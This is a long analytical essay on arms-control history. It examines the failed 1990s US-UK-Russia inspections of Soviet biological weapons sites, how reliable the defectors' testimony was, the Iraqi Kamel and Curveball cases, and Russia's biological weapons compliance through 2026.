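He traces the trouble with reciprocity back to 1990. The Americans and British wanted a challenge inspection, in which one country demands access because it suspects another of cheating. Such inspections are one-way by nature. Once Moscow had secured return visits, it could make accusations of its own and move attention away from Russia. Britain had opposed reciprocity, according to Leitenberg's slides, but the three governments accepted it in their joint statement of September 1992, which made it a condition for military sites from the start.

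The statement also postponed the most important terms. It didn't define a site, which allowed the hosts in 1993 and 1994 to count the building next door as a separate inspection. It set no date for the first military visit and no penalty for refusing one. Because it left military access to working groups, Russian negotiators could discuss it for years without breaking the agreement.

The three governments also began without a full written account of the Soviet program. Inspectors can check such an account against the buildings, staff and equipment they see, and a false entry is itself evidence. The American and British teams had only Russia's 1992 declaration, which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called incomplete and misleading in certain areas. Russia's declarations over the next three years added nothing to it.

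Russia had little to gain from the process. Help converting weapons plants might have attracted a bankrupt government, but the working groups never got to it.

Nuclear inspections from the same period suggest that better rules can matter, since the Russian military could evidently tolerate foreign inspectors at very sensitive sites when a treaty spelled out what they might see. Between March and June 1995, the United States and Russia inspected each other's missile and bomber sites under START, the treaty that cut their long-range nuclear forces. The other former Soviet republics with nuclear weapons could also inspect American sites. Russia and these republics disagreed with the United States about a number of procedures, but the inspections ended on schedule and a standing commission took up the disputes.

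But START regulated weapons that both sides were allowed to have, whereas declaring biological weapons work done after 1975 meant admitting a treaty violation. More precise rules would have exposed Russian evasion sooner, but they would not have given the Defense Ministry a reason to confess. The main weakness of the design explanation is that the vague terms made delay easy but don't explain why Russia wanted to delay.

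A penalty might have given Russia a reason to disclose more. Iraq, which was under sanctions and subject to UN inspections authorized by the Security Council, first admitted to an offensive biological program in July 1995 but still denied having put any agents into weapons. After General Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan the next month, Iraq released a great deal of new information, including details of filled bombs and missile warheads, according to ACDA. American officials thought this account was still incomplete, but it went much further than anything Russia had provided. However, Iraq had just lost a war, and the United States and Britain had no comparable leverage over Russia, a nuclear power with a Security Council veto.

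### Other Western priorities

Another explanation for the collapse is that Washington and London had some influence over Yeltsin but preferred to use it for other things. Kelly says the hardest task was keeping political attention on the agreement, because it competed with other sensitive Russian issues that were more likely to be resolved. According to Leitenberg's slides, the two governments did not want to weaken Yeltsin, just as they had earlier feared weakening Mikhail Gorbachev.

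The agenda of the January 1994 summit was crowded. According to the record, Clinton first covered the removal of nuclear weapons from Ukraine, two START treaties and a contract worth at least $12 billion to buy uranium from Russia. He then gave a few sentences to biological weapons, which he called "old business". When Yeltsin denied the charge, Clinton moved on to chemical weapons, nuclear testing, missile defense, a radar station in Latvia and Russian arms sales to Iran.

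The records of this summit show Clinton's strong personal support for Yeltsin, according to the National Security Archive (2024). *The Clinton-Yeltsin Relationship in Their Own Words* (Savranskaya and Sarotte, 2018) says that Clinton saw Yeltsin as indispensable and worked to help him win reelection in 1996. Primakov's letter arrived two months before that election, a poor time for Washington to restart a quarrel about secret weapons. That may be why the letter went unanswered, but this is only an inference from the dates, since nobody has publicly explained the lack of a reply.

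Western leaders kept raising the issue. Defense Secretary William Perry brought it up in Moscow in March 1994, Clinton raised it again with Yeltsin that September, and Christopher tried too. A joint commission under Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister also discussed it without result. *Arms Control and the U.S. Russian Relationship*, a policy text written in 1996, recognized that Washington and London were frustrated and recommended pressing the Russian government "at the highest level". By then American leaders had been doing so for years, but without attaching consequences to a refusal.

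Congress tried to make disarmament aid conditional on arms control compliance. An early law on aid for dismantling Soviet strategic weapons required the president to certify that the recipient was "committed to" moving toward compliance with its arms control agreements, which a promise could satisfy. In 1995 Congress passed a defense bill with a more specific condition, that Russia agree with the United States and Britain on common procedures for visits to Russian military biological facilities. President Clinton vetoed the bill.

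The condition on the aid addressed the right obstacle, since the talks had stalled over procedures. But the aid paid for work that the United States badly wanted done, including the destruction of nuclear missiles once aimed at American cities. Withholding it would have hurt Washington as well as Moscow, and Russian generals who disliked disarmament might not have minded losing the money. Even an agreement on procedures would not have guaranteed any visits.

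Russia could refuse with few consequences because Western governments had other priorities, but that does not explain why it refused. Yeltsin depended on American goodwill, so he should have been more willing to open three institutes if doing so had been easy.

### Russia's objections

Russian officials gave a different account. At the January 1994 summit, Grachev presented Russia as a cooperative partner that had already received Western experts, agreed to more visits and wanted an international system for verifying the BWC. He asked only for equal treatment, saying "we must insist on reciprocity." According to Leitenberg's slides, Russian negotiators also argued that the lack of clear rules on earlier visits had led the Americans and British to make false accusations. ACDA reports that in 1995 Russian officials repeated their concerns that the United States was itself breaking the treaty.

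Some of Russia's demands were reasonable. A host can fairly ask for written rules before it admits suspicious foreigners to a military laboratory, and Kelly himself thought the 1991 visits had shown the need for them. The American laboratories overseas were military units that studied dangerous diseases, as Russia said its closed institutes did. A Russian officer could ask why he should have to take those laboratories on trust if secrecy at Kirov was suspicious.

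The complaint that the process was one-sided is weaker. The two sides had made about the same number of visits, and Russia had more access to military sites. Its delegation had toured three former American weapons centers, while the Russian Defense Ministry's institutes stayed closed. Later rounds would have been unequal, but only because the Soviet program had been so large.

In September 1992 the Russian government signed a statement conceding that production lines had existed until that year. This contradicts the claim that the accusations were false and shows that the 1991 visitors were right to suspect a weapons program.

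The demand for access to overseas laboratories also created a problem that the three governments could not solve by themselves, because inspectors needed the consent of the countries where the laboratories were. The same was true of former Soviet plants outside Russia. Kelly calls the question of sites in third countries insurmountable. He doesn't say who raised the separate matter of sites active before 1975, but inspecting them was of little use for checking compliance, because nothing done there before the treaty entered into force could have violated it.

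The Russian case helps explain how the talks could fail without anyone openly ending them, because officials who sincerely resented the inspections and officials who had something to hide could make the same demands. Moscow has never dropped the argument about foreign laboratories. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article on the treaty's recent troubles, describes Russian leaders calling for a binding inspection protocol while complaining about American "overseas military biological activities".

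### The drug industry and the inspection protocol

The trilateral process also damaged a wider attempt at verification. In January 1995 BWC members began negotiating in Geneva on a protocol that would add declarations and inspections to the treaty. American support for the protocol depended partly on the drug industry, which owned many of the sites that inspectors would want to see. The Russian visits to Pfizer had made the industry wary of inspections.

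*Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control* (Levy, 1999) reports that the Russians appear to have learned no secrets at Pfizer's two sites. But the government had given them wide access over the industry's objections, and drug companies concluded that they could not rely on it to protect their commercial information. The chemical industry, by contrast, had helped write the inspection rules for the treaty banning chemical weapons. It joined those talks in the 1970s, formed study groups and hosted trial inspections before the real ones began. Pfizer had to accept Russian visitors under rules that governments had written in a hurry for another purpose.

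The United States had no detailed negotiating position in Geneva until January 1998, three years into the talks. It then proposed yearly declarations, voluntary visits, visits to clear up ambiguities, and challenge inspections that a governing body would have to approve. Even this moderate plan had opponents in Washington. Levy reports that the Commerce and Defense Departments doubted that inspections could detect cheating and worried that inspectors would wrongly accuse legitimate businesses.

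In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Kelly calls the reaction of Pfizer and its trade association "a contributory factor". That modest wording seems right, because the treaty's members also had deep scientific and legal disagreements, and the doubts about detection did not depend on what happened at Pfizer.

The Russian half of the process may have strengthened those doubts, because even well-informed teams had found no conclusive proof. Kelly, who favored inspections, wrote in 2002 that no procedure yet devised could establish whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. A skeptic could use that to argue against any protocol. But the protocol's supporters could answer that the trilateral teams had worked without proper declarations and had never reached the most important sites, so their experience was a poor test of a full system.

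### Kelly's lessons

Kelly does not regard the process as a complete failure. He credits it with encouraging Yeltsin to admit the Soviet violation and to give up the right to retaliate in kind against a biological attack. Moscow had reserved that right when it joined the Geneva Protocol. Yeltsin made the admission in January 1992, eight months before the agreement, so only the earlier protests and visits can have influenced it.

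Of Kelly's eight lessons, the record most strongly supports his demand for a full account of past work. He would accept an oral presentation but prefers a written one, and he suggests giving it in confidence to avoid spreading dangerous knowledge. The 1994 meetings were confidential and Russia still held back, so the risk of spreading such knowledge does not excuse its silence. The meetings also show that asking for an account is not enough to get one. The request was useful as an early test of cooperation. Russia had failed that test by October 1994, but the Americans and British kept negotiating about visits.

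His lesson about reciprocity is only partly convincing. He thinks tougher bargaining might have prevented the return visits, but he concedes that reciprocity kept the process going and probably helped persuade Soviet laboratory directors to accept foreigners. Without it there might have been no visits at all. He also doesn't mention one benefit of the return visits. The 1991 tour convinced Ken Alibek that the American program was over and helped lead to his defection.

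Kelly also recommends setting clear technical objectives that inspectors can observe and check. This is sound advice for the visiting side, but the Rules of the Road turned a similar idea into an obstacle by requiring the host to agree to the objectives. Kelly also warns that true short-notice inspections are hard to achieve, and how well the Russian sites had prepared supports this.

He was troubled that many senior directors of Biopreparat institutes were still in charge in 2002, and he thought this called into question Russia's commitment to ending the program. The talks support his concern, since officials of the old program helped negotiate its inspection. But the directors' staying in charge is weaker evidence of the government's intentions, because few other people could have run those institutes and Yeltsin left many Soviet officials in place elsewhere.

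The teams before and after the agreement had at most 15 members, including interpreters and support staff, and Kelly wanted a wider range of experts for follow-up visits. He also warned that politics and other intelligence can influence technical judgments, especially when the host withholds information, and that managed access works only if the host cooperates. The contrast between Evans Medical and the Russian sites supports the last point. Larger teams would probably have learned more at Berdsk or Omutninsk, but they would not have helped at institutes that inspectors could not enter.

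His remaining lesson is that inspectors need good intelligence, and above all credible defectors, when the host will not give an honest account. Because Russia never supplied a baseline of its own, the trilateral inspectors compared what they saw with the defectors' testimony, and any mistakes in that testimony could have led to mistakes in their conclusions.

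## How well the defectors' claims held up

Later evidence has confirmed most of what Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek said about Biopreparat, where both men had worked. Their claims about the Defense Ministry's weapons are less well confirmed, mainly because few outsiders have been able to check them.

| Claim | Who made it and how he knew | What later evidence showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
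| Biopreparat was a civilian front for weapons work | Pasechnik and Alibek, from direct experience | Katayev's papers, Yeltsin's admission, Domaradskij's memoir and the site visits all agree | Confirmed |
| Biopreparat was developing plague that antibiotics could not treat | Pasechnik, who worked on part of the project | Plague laboratories at Obolensk; misleading answers in Leningrad; a new insider report in 1992 | Project well supported; no sign of a finished weapon |
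| The Vector institute at Koltsovo was secretly working on smallpox | Alibek, who approved money for it | Staff admitted smallpox work in 1991; their superiors denied it | Probable |
| Scientists there may have combined smallpox with Ebola | Alibek, who inferred it from later publications | American experts disputed it | Unproven |
| The Stepnogorsk plant was built to make anthrax for weapons | Alibek, who had directed it | American teams inspected the plant and found live anthrax spores | Confirmed |
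| An institute was studying how to release germs from a low-flying vehicle | Pasechnik, whose institute received the order | Alibek confirmed that the vehicle was a cruise missile | Project supported; no sign of a finished missile |
| The military stored hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox | Alibek, who did not explain his figures | The Politburo discussed destroying a stockpile; no outsider measured it | Stockpile confirmed; amounts unverified |
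| The military armed intercontinental missiles with germs | Alibek, from a planning meeting and what a general told him | Leitenberg and Zilinskas found no evidence of such a warhead | Plan plausible; weapon unsupported |
| Soviet aircraft attacked Afghan guerrillas with glanders | Alibek, from a senior officer | No confirmation | Unsupported |

Kelly concluded that the trilateral visits had confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites the teams entered and had given the inspectors confidence in what he said about other places. That confidence is reasonable for other Biopreparat institutes, many of which Pasechnik had toured, but less so for military depots, which he knew about mostly from other people.

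### Plague and smallpox

Pasechnik's claim that the resistant plague was unfinished has held up well. Leitenberg writes that by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them, but that its stockpile still contained only strains that had not been genetically modified. The British and American protest of August 1992 described Russian work toward industrial production of a resistant strain, which suggests that production had not begun when Pasechnik left.

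The evidence on smallpox is less complete. Alibek knew about the research at Vector as the manager who funded it, and the best outside support is still what the institute's staff told visitors in January 1991. The claim is also less surprising because, according to Zilinskas, the military had developed a smallpox weapon before Biopreparat existed. In the early 1970s, wind carried virus from an open-air test to a research ship on the Aral Sea, infecting a scientist aboard and starting a fatal outbreak in the ship's home port.

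Later access to Vector could not settle whether the institute had held smallpox virus in 1991, because Russia's official samples moved there in 1994. In 2001, Dawn described Vector as the keeper of one of the world's two official collections.

### Stockpiles and missiles

Alibek and Handelman state the stockpile figures as fact in the prologue to their book. A year earlier, Alibek had told Frontline that nobody had calculated a total. The military destroyed the stockpile between 1989 and 1991, so inspectors could not have measured it even if Russia had opened the depots.

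The production capacity of Soviet plants is also easy to confuse with their actual output. *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, a 2002 Congressional Research Service study, cites an estimate that Stepnogorsk alone could have produced about 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days. That figure is the wartime capacity of a reserve plant, not a measure of how much anthrax the Soviet Union had in storage.

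The missile claim depends on the 1988 planning meeting. Three colonels asked Alibek how long it would take to prepare enough agent for the SS-18, a large missile with multiple warheads, and he answered ten to fourteen days. Alibek witnessed this planning directly, but he never saw the colonels again, and he writes that Biopreparat paid little attention to how the military would deploy its products.

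Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that the Soviet Union never put a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile into service. They also found that work on a cruise missile began only in the last years of the Cold War, which fits Pasechnik's description of an early research project. The only weapons they could describe were a large bomb packed with small explosive ones and a sprayer for aircraft. In his review of their book, Carus found it hard to believe that such a huge program had produced so little.

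His doubt is fair, because the military's records are closed, so a missing document proves less than it would in an open archive. Still, Alibek's account of the meeting and the historians' conclusion can both be right. The military may have planned the warhead in 1988 and dropped the plan when destruction of the stockpile began the next year. This would not explain another claim in Alibek's book, that the Soviet Union had adapted single-warhead missiles to carry germs by the 1970s. He was a student and then a junior scientist in that decade, and he gives no source for the claim.

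### What Western aid opened up

Western governments got into far more former weapons sites by offering money than by demanding inspections. After the Soviet Union dissolved, its successor states cut the institutes' budgets, and thousands of weapons scientists lost their jobs or most of their pay. American officials feared that some would sell their knowledge or germ cultures to hostile governments or terrorists.

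In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded a center in Moscow to pay former weapons scientists for peaceful research, and it began making grants in 1994. The center paid scientists through their own bank accounts so that institute directors could not divert the money, and it had the right to audit the projects. Other American programs paid for safer laboratories, secure storage of germs and the demolition of old production lines. The work gave American officials routine access to the buildings. By 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service, more than forty research and production sites had taken part, and a project at one site had often helped to open others.

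The most revealing of these sites was Stepnogorsk, a facility in Kazakhstan that no trilateral team had visited. In 1994 the Kazakh government let the United States secretly remove a store of weapons-grade uranium. Andy Weber, an American diplomat who worked on that operation, says in The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire* that the operation brought the two countries closer and that they "built on that trust". In 1995 the Kazakh government gave him permission to visit Stepnogorsk.

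The Americans' findings there supported Alibek's account of a factory ready to make anthrax by the ton if Moscow gave the order. Zilinskas adds that the military had moved production to the plant from Sverdlovsk after the 1979 accident. The United States agreed to pay for the plant's demolition, which was expected to cost $10 million. A US military team preparing for this work found live anthrax spores in one of the pipes in October 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Stockpiles Cause Concern*. Together with the plant's enormous size and the testimony of the man who had run it, the spores leave little room for doubt that there was a weapons program, though they would not prove it alone. The US Defense Department took down two of the former production buildings in 2006, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*.

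Kazakhstan had less to lose than Russia by opening such a plant, because the Soviet government had built it and broken the treaty. The Kazakh government could also gain money and goodwill by helping to dismantle it. In Russia, institute directors had a reason to admit visitors who brought grants instead of accusations. Weber said in Statecraft's *How to Secure Weapons Grade Uranium* that the aid program "gave us a reason to be there" and that being on the ground was the Americans' best source of information. He jokingly called the method "ASKINT", after the intelligence abbreviations SIGINT (intercepts) and HUMINT (spies).

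The aid programs also showed that the Soviet complex was larger than most analysts had assumed when the work began. This supports the defectors' general account of its size but does not confirm their exact figures. Access did not confirm everything Alibek said, even in Kazakhstan, where some American experts disputed his assessment of equipment found at a plant, according to the Congressional Research Service.

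Kelly, however, wrote that these aid projects had built some confidence about dismantlement but had rarely given any insight into past programs. Scientists who depended on foreign grants had little reason to volunteer a confession, and the visitors had come to build working relationships, which hard questions might have damaged. The aid also went mostly to Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites.

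### Which claims were reliable

The defectors were most reliable about work they had done or supervised, including the civilian cover, the plague project and Stepnogorsk. Claims Alibek had heard from officers, such as the alleged attack in Afghanistan, still have no support.

This pattern arose partly because outsiders could visit civilian institutes, which the two defectors knew well, but never reached the military sites that the defectors knew mostly by hearsay. Nobody has shown that the hearsay was false, but historians have good reason to rely on Alibek's description of a plant he ran and much less reason to repeat his figure for a depot that others ran.

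The defectors' reliability also depended on the subject. Both men were good sources on how Biopreparat was organized, who worked there and what its projects were meant to achieve. Alibek was weaker on quantities, targets and the intentions of other governments. Even a senior manager could easily be wrong about these without access to the military's inventories and war plans.

Alibek's direct knowledge ended when he left Biopreparat in February 1992, so what he later said about Russian activities was increasingly inference. His public statements about the past also grew firmer over time, including those about which American cities were targets and how large the stockpile was. His original debriefings would show whether he was more cautious in 1992, but they are still secret. Pasechnik's account is less likely to have changed over time, because his questioners wrote down his claims within weeks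 of his arrival and he gave few interviews afterward.

### Hussein Kamel

Two Iraqi cases show that much also depends on who receives the testimony. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose and give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and set up a commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did. In March 1995 Iraq still claimed that its biological program had consisted of ten people doing defensive research. UNSCOM did not believe this, partly because Iraq could not account for large amounts of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. That July Iraq admitted to an offensive program but still did not disclose any finished weapons.

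General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's secret weapons programs, left Baghdad for Jordan on August 7. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes what followed. On August 17 Iraqi officials withdrew the declaration they had submitted less than two weeks earlier and told UNSCOM that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. They blamed Kamel for hiding this from everyone, including his own government. Three days later an Iraqi general sent the inspectors to a farm he said was Kamel's. In a locked chicken house they found boxes holding more than half a million pages of documents, most of them about nuclear work.

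The defection produced its biggest disclosures before Kamel told the inspectors anything, since UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, did not question him until August 22. Iraqi officials could not know how much Kamel would reveal, and they apparently decided to give their own account first. Moscow had answered Pasechnik's defection with denials, but Iraq badly wanted sanctions lifted and already had inspectors in the country.

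UNSCOM's record of the interview, *Note for the File*, shows several good checks on Kamel's reliability. Nobody doubted who he was or that he had held the posts he claimed. Ekéus and two specialists questioned him in person for about three hours. One of them, Maurizio Zifferero of the International Atomic Energy Agency, showed him a document that someone had supposedly sent him. Kamel said it was a forgery and pointed out mistakes in it. Zifferero had already concluded the same, so this was a useful test of whether Kamel would endorse false evidence. Kamel also admitted several times that he could not remember a detail.

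UNSCOM said it could give "no assurances as to the correctness and comprehensiveness" of Iraq's August account and demanded a new declaration with supporting documents. The papers from the farm were incomplete. An expert interviewed by PBS said the biological files described only research, with nothing about putting germs into weapons.

The interview also had weaknesses. When Kamel said there had been "very few" biological warheads, Ekéus asked, "25?", and Kamel said yes. Iraq had given UNSCOM that number five days earlier, so Kamel's agreement was weak evidence. He also contradicted himself about when Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons, saying first that it was after the inspectors arrived and then that it was before.

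But Kamel said that "nothing remained" of the weapons, although he warned that Iraq had kept missile blueprints and two launchers. President George W. Bush and Secretary of State Colin Powell later cited only part of his testimony when they argued for war with Iraq. According to Democracy Now!, the public did not learn that he had also reported the weapons' destruction until a Newsweek reporter obtained the transcript. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles. The Arms Control Association reported that a presidential commission then concluded that American intelligence had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons.

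### Curveball

Much of the false American case that Iraq had biological weapons came from an Iraqi code-named Curveball. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) identifies him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, who arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The Germans passed his reports to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which shared them with the CIA.

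In October 2002 the American agencies changed their formal assessment from saying that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying that it had them. Curveball was their main source for the mobile plants. On February 5, 2003, Powell told the Security Council about an Iraqi eyewitness and said that other sources had corroborated the account. The United States invaded Iraq the next month.

With Curveball, the Americans skipped almost every check that the British had made on Pasechnik and UNSCOM had made on Kamel. Only one American, a DIA official, had met Curveball before the war, and he worried that Curveball might be an alcoholic and was not certain of his identity. The Germans refused to let the CIA question Curveball or to hand over the original transcripts. CIA analysts had to work from English translations of German reports on conversations held in English and Arabic, so they could not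 tell whether inconsistencies came from Curveball or the translators.

The DIA did not try to establish whether he was reliable. It believed analysts should judge a source by whether his information matched what they had from elsewhere. This is a poor way to catch a fabricator, who can pass the test by telling analysts what they already expect to hear. The other sources on the mobile plants offered hearsay.

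Another apparent check probably never took place. In December 2002 an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, wrote that American contractors had replicated Curveball's design and that "it works". Milton Leitenberg investigated after the war and concluded that nobody had built a copy and that only drawings existed (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). Even a working copy would have shown only that such a plant was possible, not that Iraq had one.

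Some officials raised doubts in time. Margaret Henoch, a CIA manager, objected to relying on thirdhand reports, and the German service refused to vouch for the information. Her superior, Tyler Drumheller, says he warned both McLaughlin and the CIA's director, George Tenet, before Powell's speech. McLaughlin and Tenet deny that anyone told them the source might be a fabricator. Prados finds their denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The agency's weapons analysts had already used Curveball's reports in the October assessment, so admitting he was unreliable would have meant admitting a serious mistake. The CIA did not formally withdraw his reports until June 2004.

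### How much a second witness adds

Powell's claim of corroboration and Kamel's agreement to the number 25 raise the same problem. Two people who agree may provide two pieces of evidence or only one, depending on how each of them came to know. A rule from probability theory, Bayes' rule, makes the difference precise:

odds after the testimony = odds before it × (chance of the testimony if the charge is true ÷ chance of it if the charge is false)

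Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that a country has a secret weapons program. An engineer says it does. The investigator judges that the engineer would be five times as likely to say this if the program existed than if it did not. The odds become 5 to 1, or a probability of about 83 percent.

If a driver who has never spoken to the engineer then describes the same program from what he saw himself, and his account is equally good evidence, the odds rise to 25 to 1, or about 96 percent. But a driver who only repeats what the engineer told him would say the same thing whether or not the program existed, so the probability stays at 83 percent.

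Many real witnesses fall in between. If the driver saw a little himself but learned the rest from the engineer, his account might double the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 percent.

Pasechnik and Alibek gave separate and nearly independent accounts of Biopreparat's purpose, and each could describe work he had done himself. But Alibek's questioners already knew Pasechnik's story and could have steered him toward it, as Ekéus did with Kamel. Both men also needed a new country to accept them, which gave them a similar reason to exaggerate. Even so, Alibek's account of Biopreparat added a great deal to Pasechnik's.

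Alibek provided much less corroboration for claims about military stocks and war plans, where he and Pasechnik may have relied on the same officers. According to Zilinskas, Biopreparat's scientists learned about such things from military colleagues, while working together or in relaxed moments. Alibek recalls smoking in the hallway with the colonels during a break in the 1988 missile meeting, and remarks that he could learn more this way than from a month of memos. His claim about intercontinental missiles lacked even apparent support from Pasechnik, who described a cruise missile.

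The result also depends on the starting odds. An official who put the chance that Moscow had such a program at 10 percent would raise it to about 36 percent after one witness of this quality, and to about 74 percent after two independent ones. British analysts who knew the pre-1989 intelligence started with higher odds.

Published accounts can also appear to confirm each other when they share a source. The Congressional Research Service's study takes much of its description of Soviet weapons from Alibek's book and two books by journalists. Treating the study as separate confirmation of Alibek's claims would count some of his testimony twice.

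## Judging Russia's compliance without access, 1996 to 2026

After the trilateral talks ended in 1996, the Russian military kept its three biological institutes closed to foreign inspectors. The institutes now form the 48th Central Scientific Research Institute, with centers in Kirov, Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk) and Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk). No defector of Pasechnik's or Alibek's standing has publicly described what they do today. Zilinskas points out that even the earlier insiders came from the civilian side of the program, and that military officers have spoken about it only to deny it. Outsiders have had to rely on American findings drawn from secret intelligence, and on photographs, purchase records and leaked papers.

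### How the American finding changed

In its compliance reports to Congress, the State Department first accused Russia of noncompliance, then expressed only doubts, and later accused it again. Ford, an assistant secretary of state when he reviewed these reports, quotes the editions up to 2020. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's article *Russian Biological Facility Build-up Underscores Need for Enhanced Transparency* quotes the 2023 edition. The Geopost's *Inside A Secret, Expanding Russian Lab Site With A Bioweapons Legacy* (2024), a reprint of an investigation by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, quotes the April 2024 edition.

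| Year | What the State Department concluded about Russia |
|---|---|
| 2005 | It "continues to maintain an offensive BW program in violation of the Convention" |
| 2010 | It was doing dual-use research, with "no indications" of a forbidden purpose; whether it had dealt with the Soviet legacy "remains unclear" |
| 2020 | The available information "does not allow" the conclusion that it had destroyed or converted the old program |
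| 2023 | It "maintains an offensive [biological weapons] program" and is violating the treaty |
| 2024 | The same, and the Soviet program "was absorbed, not dismantled" |
| 2025 | The same, and the program is "highly capable" and able to produce and deploy agents |

In 2005 the department accused Russia of breaking Article I, the ban on weapons work. In its public findings of 2010 and 2020, it expressed doubt only about Article II, the duty to destroy or convert an old program. By 2023 it was again accusing Russia of running a weapons program.

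Ford attributes the pattern to Moscow cheating more when its relations with Washington are bad. But the same pattern would appear if Washington accused Russia more readily at those times. The mild finding of 2010 came while President Barack Obama was trying to improve relations. It also came five years after a presidential commission condemned the intelligence on Iraq, which may have made officials more careful. Politics alone doesn't explain the recent findings well, because the Biden administration made the accusation and the Trump administration repeated it in April 2025.

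The department now believes the program has continued since Soviet times. If so, its officials either missed it in 2010 or chose not to mention it. Either possibility is a reason to be cautious about any single year's finding, whether for or against Russia.

### The evidence in the public reports

The public reports contain little direct evidence of weapons work. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Names Alleged Treaty Violators*, the 2005 edition cited Moscow's refusal to give information about past and current work, and the former Soviet weapons officials who still held influential posts. That edition also noted that much Russian research had legitimate defensive uses but could help an offensive program. Russia's Foreign Ministry complained that Washington had published no "concrete facts".

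The same edition shows that these findings can differ from the intelligence agencies' view. American policymakers believed that Cuba had at least a limited offensive effort, while the intelligence agencies unanimously held that this was unclear. The department recorded no such disagreement over Russia.

In 2025 the department again relied mostly on evidence of secrecy and construction. It cited expensive renovations at Sergiyev Posad, yearly declarations that it called incomplete and misleading, Russia's failure to declare any of its military sites, and a Russian law that punishes anyone who discloses information about the Soviet program. The department also described key sites as still closed "nearly 30 years" after Boris Yeltsin's decree of April 1992. By April 2025 it had been 33 years, so officials had probably copied at least some of the text from an earlier edition, and the repeated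 finding may not reflect new evidence.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* made the same complaint as Russian officials, that the evidence was thin. Andrew Weber, the former diplomat who had gained access to Stepnogorsk and later worked on biological defense at the Pentagon, defended the American finding. He told RFE/RL that the sanctions Washington imposed on the military institutes in May 2021 were "the tip of the iceberg" and that the United States had "massive quantities of high-quality intelligence" about illegal work there.

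Weber was in a position to know, and he may be right. But American officials were also confident in their secret evidence about Iraq, another country with a record of illegal work and false declarations, and they were wrong. The comparison is limited because UN inspectors had spent years inside Iraq and had supervised the destruction of its main biological weapons plant, while no foreigner has confirmed that Russia's military institutes gave up anything.

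### New buildings at Sergiyev Posad

On October 25, 2024, the Washington Post published an analysis of satellite photographs of Sergiyev Posad-6, the military site where Soviet scientists had worked on smallpox and other viruses. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary, *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia*, construction began on ten new buildings, totaling more than 250,000 square feet, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

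Four of the buildings had an unusually large amount of air-handling equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images show unusual expansion at closed Soviet biolaboratory near Sergiev Posad*. Pictures taken during construction showed rooms divided into compartments and a tunnel leading to what was probably a small power plant. Experts said these features were consistent with laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. Officials told the Post that the images could not show whether Russia planned to develop weapons there.

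RFE/RL found footage of Sergei Shoigu, then the defense minister, touring the site in January 2024. The video showed an airlock and a tank that could belong to a system for treating laboratory wastewater. The Defense Ministry had removed the sound from part of the footage. A building subcontractor had described the project on its website as a "business center". Procurement records showed that in the last three months of 2021, the 48th Institute spent more on equipment than in the previous five years combined. The government classified such records from 2022.

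These details make it very likely that Russia has built high-security laboratories at the site, and Russian officials hardly dispute this. The institute's head, Sergei Borisevich, told the Defense Ministry's newspaper in April 2024 that the site was part of the country's "biological defense system", meant to protect troops and civilians. The silent footage and the "business center" label may not be attempts at concealment, though they look like it. The ministry itself published the tour, and the label may have been just a contractor's careless description.

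An airlock protects the surrounding area whatever the scientists inside are doing, so its presence doesn't show what a laboratory is for. The timing of the spending is also ambiguous. It began months before the invasion of Ukraine, which might suggest preparation for war, but that was also the second year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when any government had reason to invest in virus laboratories.

Russia's yearly declarations to other BWC members are harder to explain, because Russia has kept reporting that it has "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research. NTI notes that this contradicts Borisevich's description of the site. If the new laboratories are defensive, Russia should have declared them. The omission breaks a political commitment and gives other governments a fair reason to ask questions. However, an army might also hide defensive work to keep an enemy from learning its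 weaknesses.

RFE/RL also found patents and scientific papers from the institute about pathogens in airborne form. Dmitry Pruss, a molecular biologist in the United States who reviewed them for RFE/RL, saw no civilian need for this work. This is stronger evidence than the buildings, but a military laboratory could also study airborne germs to test vaccines and masks, which the treaty permits. The American and British visitors to Obolensk in 1991 had the same difficulty interpreting its explosive test chamber.

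Milton Leitenberg told RFE/RL that Russia was "almost certainly" still building biological weapons. He added that all but two or three members of an informal group of about 50 specialists from 11 countries would agree without reservation. Their agreement deserves some weight, since several have worked for governments and may know more than they can publish. But their judgments are not fully independent, because they have discussed the question for 25 years and have read many of the same sources.

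Leitenberg also regrets a missed chance to see the site. He says the Western governments could have chosen to visit three military institutes but picked four Biopreparat laboratories because Pasechnik had described them so well. Alibek's account casts doubt on whether they could have visited military sites, since he recalled a general ruling them out before the first visit.

### Leaked papers from Yekaterinburg

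The closest thing to new insider testimony came in spring 2026 from the Dossier Center, an investigative group founded by the exiled Kremlin opponent Mikhail Khodorkovsky. The group obtained hundreds of documents about Russia's military chemical and biological institutes, some public and some from people familiar with the work. It also interviewed a Russian scientist who knew the 48th Institute well but did not give his name.

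Dossier Center's *Ужасы нашего городка* describes the Yekaterinburg branch, which is on the site that released anthrax in 1979. At least 102 researchers work there. In the late 2010s the branch opened a laboratory to make substances that regulate processes in the body, at a cost of more than 214 million rubles (about $2.9 million). It bought some of the laboratory's Western equipment through intermediaries.

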